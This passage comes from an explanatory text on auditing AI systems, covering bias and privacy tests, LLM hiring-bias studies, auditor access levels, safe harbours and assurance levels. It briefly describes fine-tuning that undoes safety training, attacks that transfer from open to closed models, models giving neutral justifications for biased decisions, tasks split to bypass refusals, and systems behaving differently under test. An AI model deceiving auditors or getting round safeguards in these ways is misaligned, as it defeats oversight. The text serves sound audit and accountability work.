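Permutation importance can also mislead. Age and years of experience carry much of the same information, so when the auditor shuffles one, the model can still use the other, and both may look unimportant. Shuffling also creates impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the model's behaviour on them may have little bearing on how it treats real ones. Permutation importance is also an average over many applicants, so it doesn't tell a rejected applicant about her own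 case. A counterfactual explanation is more useful to her because it identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, such as one more year of experience. There may be many such changes, though, and somebody has to choose which one to tell her.

### Leaks of training data

A privacy audit examines, among other things, whether outsiders can use a model to learn about people in its training data. In a membership inference test, the auditor plays an attacker who has a person's record and tries to determine whether the developer trained the model on it. If the developer used only the records of employees whom a retailer had dismissed, for instance, an attacker who found that a person's record was in the training data would learn that the person had been dismissed.

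The auditor assembles some records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not. Models are often more confident about cases they have already seen, so she flags every record on which the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off and then scores the attack:

Attack advantage = share of members flagged − share of non-members flagged

Random guessing gives an advantage of zero, while flagging 65 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members gives an advantage of 0.15.

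An attack with a low average success rate may still succeed almost every time on a few people with unusual records, so the auditor should also check how many members she can identify with very few false alarms. A stronger attack might succeed where hers failed. The comparison can instead overstate the leak. If the members applied in 2023 and the non-members in 2025, she may only have shown that the model treats old applications differently from new ones. This problem is serious for language models because their developers rarely disclose the training data, so an outside auditor may have no reliable set of non-members.

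In other attacks, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data or to copy the model by sending it many queries. Developers can also build in a privacy guarantee with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. The limit holds even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but the noise may make the model less accurate.

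### Choosing a configuration and testing it again

A developer can build the same tool with different settings, variables or training data, and improving one property often worsens another. Koshiyama and colleagues illustrate this with a chart that plots each configuration by its accuracy and its statistical parity difference, a measure of bias. Only three configurations meet their limits, which are a parity difference between −0.1 and 0.1 and an accuracy of at least 0.53. The developer can then choose among those three on other grounds, such as how easy they are to explain.

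The chart shows the trade-off, but whether a tool passes depends mostly on where the limits are set. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest setting them in consultation with the business and its users, and by looking at standards and regulations. The hiring tool in the example makes 278 correct decisions out of 400, an accuracy of about 0.70, and has a parity difference of −0.07. It would be comfortably inside the permitted region despite failing the four-fifths test. A tool that rejected everybody would also be inside the region. It would be right about all 220 unqualified applicants, giving it an accuracy of 0.55, and its parity difference would be zero. A sensible chart for hiring would need at least one more limit, such as a minimum true positive rate.

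In another of the survey's examples, the company drops every variable with an importance below 0.025, leaving 8 of the original 20. It then holds less personal data and has a simpler model to explain, but Koshiyama and colleagues warn that this model may be easier to reverse-engineer.

If no configuration is acceptable, the developer has to modify the system. It can reduce bias by altering the data before training, for example by giving more weight to members of an underrepresented group. It can also add a penalty for unequal results during training, or adjust the predictions afterwards. Some adjustments use a different cut-off for each group, which American employers cannot legally do by race or sex. The developer can improve robustness by training the model on the adversarial examples that the auditor found.

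The assessment after a fix has to cover all four risk areas again, because fixing one can make another worse. It should also use fresh data. If a developer tries a hundred configurations and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck and will probably be worse on new applicants.

### Testing language models with matched résumés

Some of these tests carry over to language models with little change. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the résumé experiments with black and white names on fourteen models, using fictitious applications for real American jobs. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The race gap was the parity difference again, the white "yes" rate minus the black one. To test its significance they used McNemar's test, which ignores all the pairs in which both applicants got the same answer:

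χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got a "yes", and c the number in which only the black applicant did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, out of 24,024 pairs. That gives a χ² of about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. But the gap was 2.12 percentage points, which would pass the four-fifths test unless fewer than about 11 per cent of the white applicants got a "yes". The retailer's tool failed the four-fifths test, but its result was not statistically significant. The main reason for the difference is the number of cases, which an auditor testing a language model can increase as far as her budget allows.

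None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so there is little evidence about the older generation. The differences between models are still enough reason to repeat an audit whenever the retailer switches models.

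The result can also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that leading models of the time showed very little bias in the usual simple tests when told not to discriminate, so an audit that used only such prompts would have passed them. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same anti-discrimination instructions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. Removing names would not necessarily have helped, because the models also reacted to the college a candidate had attended.

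A language model can also produce several outputs about one person. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both versions. When told to consider the entire profile, every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by between 1 and 3 per cent. The lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men, so an auditor who looked only at those lists might have found little to report.

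The male versions described the candidate with words like "decisive" and the female ones with words like "empathetic", so the salary gap could reflect the wording as well as the candidate's sex. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical wording. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

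The form of the answer also matters. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to judge 210 résumés in six ways, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100 and comparisons between candidates. For one software job, a model called MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A test that recorded only the yes-or-no decision would have missed this change. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a retailer that changed models and kept its old cut-off could interview quite different people.

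When the models compared two résumés, they favoured the second. Two of the four models chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when her résumé came first. Reordering the résumés is the kind of irrelevant change that belongs in Δ, and an auditor can detect its effect without a sophisticated search.

Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames and found no significant average difference between those associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and the rest. But one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other pairs the surname from the disadvantaged group got the higher score, and such differences cancel out in a group average. The cases, which the researchers picked afterwards, do not show how often such swings happen, but they do show why an auditor should also check individual fairness.

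Explainability tests are the hardest of these to apply to language models. An auditor cannot shuffle the columns of a résumé as in tabular data, but can delete a qualification and see whether the model's answer changes, as Roy and colleagues did. Explanations written by the model also need testing. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that were biased overall, so reading the reasoning did not expose the bias. When Roy and colleagues had models fill in a checklist of qualifications, the models caught between 26 per cent (MiniMax-M3) and 87 per cent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing requirements.

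### Repairs inside the model, and agents

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried editing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading. They recorded a model's activations on examples that differed by race or sex, and used the difference between the two groups' averages as a direction associated with race or sex. As the model read each résumé, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, so that this signal no longer distinguished the candidates.

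They found the directions with simple artificial examples, then retested the models on the realistic prompts where the written instructions had failed. The remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, which is good evidence that the repair generalises beyond the data used to make it. General ability fell slightly, with scores on a standard knowledge test dropping by under 0.5 per cent for two of the models and by between 1 and 3.7 per cent for the Gemma-3 models. But the repair requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer renting a commercial model does not have, and it covers only the characteristics that somebody thought to look for.

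AI agents carry out several steps of a task on their own, so bias can accumulate across steps. For example, an agent might search for candidates, rank their résumés and decide whom to invite. If each step passes women at 0.9 times the rate of men, every step meets the four-fifths threshold, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which falls below it. Errors accumulate in the same way. A mistake in the search also changes which résumés the agent ranks later, and a fixed test set for the ranking step would not capture that change.

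The auditor therefore has to test the whole process as well as its parts. Roy and colleagues similarly treat a résumé screening system's readiness for use as a property of the full system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. By that standard, the retailer would need a new test after rewriting its prompt, even if the model stayed the same.

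## What auditors are allowed to see

Every test in the previous section needs something from the auditee. An impact ratio needs records of the tool's decisions, a membership inference test needs samples of the training data, and the repair that Karvonen and Marks tried needs access to the model's internals. A company that decides what an auditor may see therefore also decides which tests she can run.

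### Seven levels of access

Koshiyama and colleagues set out seven levels of auditor access because they find the usual distinction between "black-box" and "white-box" access too crude. Black-box access lets auditors send a system inputs and read its outputs, and white-box access also lets them see how it works inside. The retailer's hiring tool shows what each of the seven levels adds.

At Level 1, process access, the auditor works through checklists and guidelines while the developer builds the tool, but never uses the tool herself. She can therefore find out that nobody tested for bias, but she cannot run the test.

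At Level 2 (model access), the auditor can send invented applications to the tool. She may know the names and ranges of the variables, but she has no real applicants' data. She can search for small changes to an application that reverse the decision and estimate which variables matter.

At Level 3, input access, the auditor also gets the applications the developer used to train and validate the tool, but not what became of the applicants. She can run the tool on real applications, compare selection rates between groups and attempt membership inference.

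At Level 4, outcome access, the auditor also sees the actual outcomes, such as which applicants turned out to be good employees. She can then compare error rates between groups and check whether the link between applications and job performance has changed over time.

At Level 5, parameter control, the auditor can change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, without knowing what type of model it is. If a tiny change to the parameters changes many decisions, the tool's good results are fragile.

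At Level 6, called "learning goal", the auditor also knows the loss function that the developer minimised in training. She can retrain the model with the same function and measure how much accuracy it would lose if the developer reduced its bias.

At Level 7, white-box access, the auditor knows everything about the model that the developer knows, including its type and architecture. She can question the choice of model and test repairs on the real system.

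Koshiyama and colleagues describe a trade-off, in which the findings become more detailed and accurate as the company reveals more:

| Level | Information kept secret | Detail of findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Very high | Low |
| 2. Model | High | Medium |
| 3. Input | High | Medium |
| 4. Outcome | High to medium | High to medium |
| 5. Parameters | Medium | High |
| 6. Learning goal | Medium | High |
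| 7. White-box | Low | Very high |

The authors based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement. Levels 2 and 3 get the same ratings, as do Levels 5 and 6, so the trade-off has only five distinct steps. How much a company reveals also depends on its business. The retailer might reveal little by naming its loss function, since many developers use the same standard ones, but a great deal by handing over thousands of job applications, which auditors can see at a much lower level of access.

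### Two laws that don't fit their levels

Koshiyama and colleagues place New York City's hiring-tool audits at Level 4, outcome access. At that level, "outcome" means the right answer, such as whether an applicant did the job well, while in an impact ratio it means only the tool's decision. Their own table puts tests for bias in outcome at Level 3 and lists recruitment as that level's typical application.

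An auditor may need even less access to calculate an impact ratio. If the retailer supplies a spreadsheet with each applicant's sex and the tool's decision, the auditor doesn't have to run the tool or read any applications. None of the seven levels describes that arrangement. A legislator who relied on the survey and demanded Level 4 access would be asking for job-performance records that the audit doesn't need.

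By contrast, Koshiyama and colleagues' survey understates the access required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which they say is only process access. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms and search engines to give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and to answer their questions, orally or in writing. The auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but confidentiality may not adversely affect the audit.

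The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives more detail on access. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the binding articles, mention personal data, internal risk analyses, algorithmic systems and testing environments, with staff available to operate them. They also cover outside contractors' material, such as the training material of a content moderation firm. An auditor who can use a testing environment has at least Level 2 access and possibly much more. The survey seems to confuse what the auditor examines, which is largely a process, with what she may see while examining it.

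The Digital Services Act gives auditors access only to what is relevant or necessary, which leaves room for dispute. It doesn't specify, for instance, whether an auditor may inspect a recommendation model's parameters. An auditor who could not audit some element has to explain why in the report.

### Should outsiders get full access?

Koshiyama and colleagues consider Level 7 more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants, since outsiders might need agreements on secrecy, intellectual property and data. They give self-driving vehicles as the typical application for this level, so the company that sells a vehicle capable of killing people would also carry out the most thorough inspection of it.

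By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors of frontier developers should have deep access to non-public information, in proportion to the risk and to the confidence the audit is meant to provide. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from such access. But the paper answers the worry about agreements well by pointing out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

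The seven levels describe access to a model, so they have no clear place for much of what Brundage and colleagues ask for, including incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. This material describes the organisation around the model. An auditor can have access to the model without access to this material, or the reverse, so a higher level does not always include everything below it, contrary to what Koshiyama and colleagues assume. Someone at Level 2 can query the hiring tool without learning whether the developer ignored a complaint about it. A contract or law would do better to specify separately which model, data, records and people the auditor may consult.

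### Are queries enough?

As of early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the leading AI models had relied on queries and a little documentation. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough. An auditor can show that a fault exists by finding a harmful answer, but can't rule one out even after a million queries, because the number of possible inputs is vastly larger.

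An auditor who can only query a system can't tell which part of it produced a response. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, for example, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access allows stronger tests. An auditor can use gradients, which measure how a slight change to each part of the input would change the output, to search for damaging inputs far more efficiently than by guessing. She can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor who can only query a model might therefore miss abilities that a thief with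 a copy of it could easily recover.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that white-box access could help auditors prove a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With queries, she can only collect examples of its behavior. With access to the model's internal activations, she could check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If they didn't, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to them. But the search may simply miss a trace that is there, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and hard to scale up. The case for white-box access is therefore much stronger for finding faults than for ruling them out.

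They also concede that some black-box attacks compete well with white-box ones, particularly against language models. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. So outsiders can sometimes get the benefits of white-box access, as long as a similar open model exists.

Casper and colleagues define "outside-the-box" access as access to information about how developers made and released a system, including code, training data and internal test results. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets, for example, found images of child abuse that others had overlooked. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Google had a point about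 code, since a model's behaviour depends mainly on its learned parameters, but that is a reason to show auditors the parameters as well rather than limit them to queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Unlike a description of the training process, queries produce evidence about the particular system under audit. They also work on any type of model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because the minimum access may not be enough. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. An AI developer could likewise give the auditor a different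 version from the one it sells, or change the model after the audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system they test is the one in use, at every proposed level of assurance except the lowest. They also want auditors to have access to versions without safeguards, to see how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. At the highest levels, auditors would track the developer's use of computing power to check that it had not secretly trained another large model. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

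The access auditors need depends on the claim they want to support. A spreadsheet can support a statement about last year's selection rates, but it can't show that a model will not help terrorists. Casper and colleagues' most practical recommendation is that auditors disclose their access and methods, so readers can judge whether the evidence could have supported the conclusion.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

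Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they show auditors. If a model leaked, competitors would get the developer's work, and the leak might help criminals. Privacy law and export controls limit who can see some material, and an auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas between them.

The simplest protection is for auditors to work at the developer's premises, on computers the developer monitors. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. Working on site is expensive, but it gives auditors flexible access while keeping the model on the premises.

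Companies that are considering a merger often put confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated digital environment, and let only a "clean team" read them. Members of that team take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could do the same, or divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none of them could leak all of it. However, auditors who each see only part of the material may miss a fault that is visible only when two pieces of evidence are put together.

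Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their tests on the model but does not let them copy it. In one proposal, they receive mock versions of the model and data, write their tests on those, and submit the tests to run on the real ones. Designing a safe interface is difficult because outputs that look harmless can reveal the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few parameters is unlikely to matter, but that sharing the products of parameters and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the other parameters. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

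A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer chip where an auditor's test can run on a developer's model without either party seeing what the other supplied. The developer therefore can't train the model on the test questions. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had so far involved only small systems not in commercial use.

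Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could read sensitive documents and summarise them for auditors without the secret details. Somebody would then have to check the model, especially if the auditee built it, because its summary could also omit evidence of wrongdoing.

A zero-knowledge proof is more rigorous. The developer first publishes a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its model, and can then prove mathematically that this model has some property, such as meeting a fairness limit on a given dataset, without revealing anything else. But such proofs still take too much computation to use at scale. They also cover only properties specified in advance, so they cannot replace an auditor who investigates unexpected findings.

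Casper and colleagues believe that safeguards of this kind, backed by confidentiality contracts and penalties, could make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is plausible, though they support it with comparisons to other industries rather than data on leaks from AI audits. These safeguards don't help if a company refuses access. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* reports that assurance providers often face barriers to accessing systems and documents. It suggests that pressure from buyers and the public may encourage companies to grant access, but that policymakers may also need to act more directly.

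### Auditing without permission

ProPublica's reporters and the researchers who sent out matched résumés did not ask the companies they studied for access. Chatbots are harder to audit this way. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that users generally need an account and that a chatbot's answers, unlike social media posts, are not public. The company can therefore end an unwelcome audit by closing the auditor's account.

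In March 2024 the main AI companies' terms of service prohibited many of the methods researchers use, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The company wrote in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

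American researchers also risk lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who circumvent technical protections on copyrighted works. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In 2022 the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but this policy covers only security research and does not stop companies from suing. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needed to explicitly protect tests for bias and harmful outputs.

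It is hard to know how much research these threats have prevented. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions with colleagues and acknowledged that this left out anyone too worried to begin. Geiger said real examples of deterred research would help make the case for protection.

### Safe harbours and the liability gap

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith, and would treat their work as authorised. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop testing if they came across personal data.

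Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research but decided for themselves what counted as good faith, so a researcher with embarrassing findings could not be sure of protection. Longpre and colleagues want somebody else to make that decision. They also suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal, which shows that companies can act without a law.

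One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. The legal promise wouldn't help them much, because anyone claiming it would have to show afterwards that they followed the rules. The technical promise is riskier, because a company that sees someone extracting weapon instructions can't easily tell why they want them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which is partly why they propose approval in advance. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law, for instance if a test produces illegal images.

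The EU gives some outsiders a right of access to platform data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a national regulator can request data from a very large platform on behalf of "vetted researchers". These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Liesenfeld, in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, explains that legislators hoped to obtain evidence about possible threats to society and democracy. A safe harbour could cover anyone who followed its rules, including journalists with no research affiliation, who would not qualify under Article 40.

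Auditors invited by a company also face legal risks. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues over an honest report because its share price fell. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so they might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues also favour a safe harbour for these auditors, but warn that a carelessly designed one could create a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. Suppose an auditor passes the retailer's hiring tool after a sloppy inspection and the tool turns out to discriminate. If the developer could cite the audit as proof of care and the auditor could cite her immunity, the rejected applicants might have nobody to sue.

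Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who can show that they followed established best practices. A legislator could narrow the gap further by stopping companies from suing over honest criticism, while leaving auditors liable to people harmed by a careless approval. The promises that Longpre and colleagues request mostly concern lawsuits by companies, since a company that agrees not to sue its critics remains just as liable to the public.

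## Audit reports and how much assurance they give

Most people who rely on an audit never see the evidence behind it. They read the report, or only its conclusion, so the auditor has to explain in the report what she examined, how sure she is and what she might have missed.

### From evidence to an opinion

Suppose the retailer's auditor expects to report that the hiring tool passed. She first sets the scope, such as one version of the tool and all applications for shop jobs between January and June. Her criterion is an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women. Her evidence is the retailer's records, in which the tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 330 of 1,000 women. Women's selection rate divided by men's is 0.825, so the tool passes.

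She then discovers that some records are missing and must judge whether the omission is material. Under the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's users. If the retailer left out 10 women whom the tool had rejected, the true ratio would be about 0.82, and few readers would act differently. If it left out 32, the ratio would drop just below 0.8, changing the result from a pass to a fail. Even ten missing records could be material if somebody had deleted them on purpose.

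An auditor who finds no material problem gives an unqualified opinion. If she finds a material problem confined to one area, such as lost records from a single region, she gives a qualified opinion and names the exception. If the problem undermines the whole claim, she gives an adverse opinion. If she could not get enough evidence to judge, she issues a disclaimer, which means she gives no opinion. She dates the report because she cannot answer for what happens afterwards.

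Brundage and colleagues want audit reports on frontier developers to include the auditor's reasoning and recommendations, and to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. The board and senior executives would get the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, because a company summarising its own audit could quote only the flattering parts.

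### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors who find nothing wrong with the same hiring tool can still give readers very different degrees of confidence in that finding. ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the assurance must still be meaningful to the report's users.

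For limited assurance, the retailer's auditor might ask how the company compiled its spreadsheet, look for odd patterns and recalculate the ratio. For reasonable assurance, she would probably also trace a sample of applications back to the original files and test whether anyone could have altered the data before it reached the spreadsheet.

Auditors word their conclusions differently for reasonable and limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive opinion, for instance that the retailer has reported its impact ratio correctly in all material respects. With limited assurance, she states that she found nothing that made her believe the figure was materially wrong. An auditor who looked at very little could honestly write the second conclusion, though a hurried reader may think the two are equivalent.

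Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a percentage. Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because the public believes an audit rules out fraud.

A certificate usually contains even less information than a limited assurance report. It lists the holder, the standard, the activities covered and the expiry date, but omits how many faults the certifier found before the company fixed them, how large a sample it checked and whether the company only just passed. Certificates for management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 typically run for three years, with a smaller check each year, and a company may replace its AI model several times in that period.

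### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

ISAE 3000 sets out how an auditor should reach a conclusion, but not what to ask the people who built a hiring tool. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon have tried to address this with a prototype that guides an assessor from the first interview to the final report.

Assessors start with a responsibility matrix, which sets the groups of people involved (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) against the stages of a system's life, from deciding what problem to solve through to monitoring. The assessor uses it to work out whom to question about what. At the retailer, a recruiter would get many questions about deployment and few about statistical modelling. The questions come from an interview protocol, and the assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

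The auditor then scores the system on a maturity matrix, which splits each stage into subcategories. Each subcategory gets one score for process and another for outcomes, on a scale of "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading". For example, a team that has never thought about monitoring is lagging, while an industry-leading team, among other things, regularly interviews users and the people the system affects.

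The report template borrows its form from accounting, with sections on purpose, scope, opinion and the basis for that opinion. The lowest score decides the rating:

| Worst result in any subcategory | Rating |
|---|---|
| The assessor could not score it for lack of access | 1. Inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2. Below baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3. Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
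| Intermediate or better | 4. Meets best practice |

These rules apply to each stage, and the worst stage sets the rating for the whole system. This stops a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average, and it discourages withholding evidence, since one refusal brings the lowest rating. But a hiring tool that is excellent apart from poor documentation at one stage gets a 2, the same as a tool that is lagging in everything, so a reader would need the individual scores to tell the two apart.

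The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. At the firm, they learned that managers had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A housing worker wanted to know what the agency's model did for people later on but had no way to find out.

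These findings are useful, but the firm had already withdrawn its tool, and the causes of a known failure are easier to find. The researchers also developed the maturity matrix partly from the interviews at that firm, so the first trial was hardly an independent test of it. They did not interview the people affected in either case. One housing worker doubted that housing applicants would understand the questions.

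The most serious gap is that Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation in either trial, although they designed the prototype to assess outcomes as well as process. Under a strict reading of their rules, both systems would have scored 1 for inadequate access.

They also interviewed six experts for 60 to 90 minutes each, after a ten-minute presentation. Three worked or had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a car company and one directed a non-profit. The experts generally found the prototype comprehensive and easy to learn, but none had used it. One considered it too high-level, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. One lawyer could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

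The researchers call their evidence exploratory. It shows that the interviews can bring problems to light, but not that the prototype finds more problems than an experienced auditor would without it, or that companies improve afterwards. The team also did not have two groups of assessors rate the same system separately, which would take little extra work and show whether the ratings depend on who gives them.

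### Four AI Assurance Levels

The more ambitious scheme of Brundage and colleagues is for frontier developers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) take up the accountants' idea that an auditor should state how much confidence she is offering. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor still has to take on trust:

| Level | Time | What auditors see | What they take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
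| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, records of decisions, past incidents, staff in several departments | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
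| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose guesses, as the paper admits.

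After three weeks of querying a system, an auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that she found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Limited assurance is worded negatively in this way. She could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and she would not know about a second system the company had hidden from her. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

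At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself. She might rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. She can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a careful fraud. At AAL-3, she could catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. The authors suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

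They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice, because most outside evaluators could only query a model. In the pilots with the deepest access that they knew of, evaluators had received little more than some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards, and one staff interview.

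The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not feasible yet. For AAL-3, auditors must track a developer's computing power to make sure it isn't hiding a model, which requires logs that the company cannot falsify. They also need software that detects changes across the company's systems as they happen. Because a leak would do more damage the more auditors can see, the secure access methods described in the previous section would have to work at full scale. AAL-4 adds checks on the chips themselves, in which inspectors would destroy samples to look for tampering. The paper estimates that, with enough investment, AAL-3 could be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but it marks both dates as uncertain.

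Because the levels describe effort and access, a higher level should mean fewer mistakes, but nobody has measured this. An AAL-2 audit by a careless team could be worse than an AAL-1 audit by a good one. Brundage and colleagues propose having a second auditor with the same access repeat some audits, which would provide the missing evidence.

### Why examine the whole company?

An audit of one AI model can be correct and still give a false impression of its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A frontier developer runs many systems, including unfinished models, versions for particular customers and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship chatbot may miss the riskiest system.

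A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it when software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model's parameters exposed on an internal server. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

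The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the models and systems, the computing hardware and the company's decision-making together. Interviews about decisions also help auditors judge the other evidence. If staff describe a habit of cutting corners before a release, the auditor has reason to distrust test results produced under the same pressure.

The case for auditing a whole company is strong when the claim is about the company's overall risk. It is weaker for narrower claims, since a bank that wants to know whether one model leaks customer data does not need an inspection of the developer's data centres. A whole-company audit also costs more and can become shallow if the auditor spreads her time over too many departments. The paper allows for audits of single components, as long as the auditor states how much of the company she did not examine.

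### Conclusions that lapse

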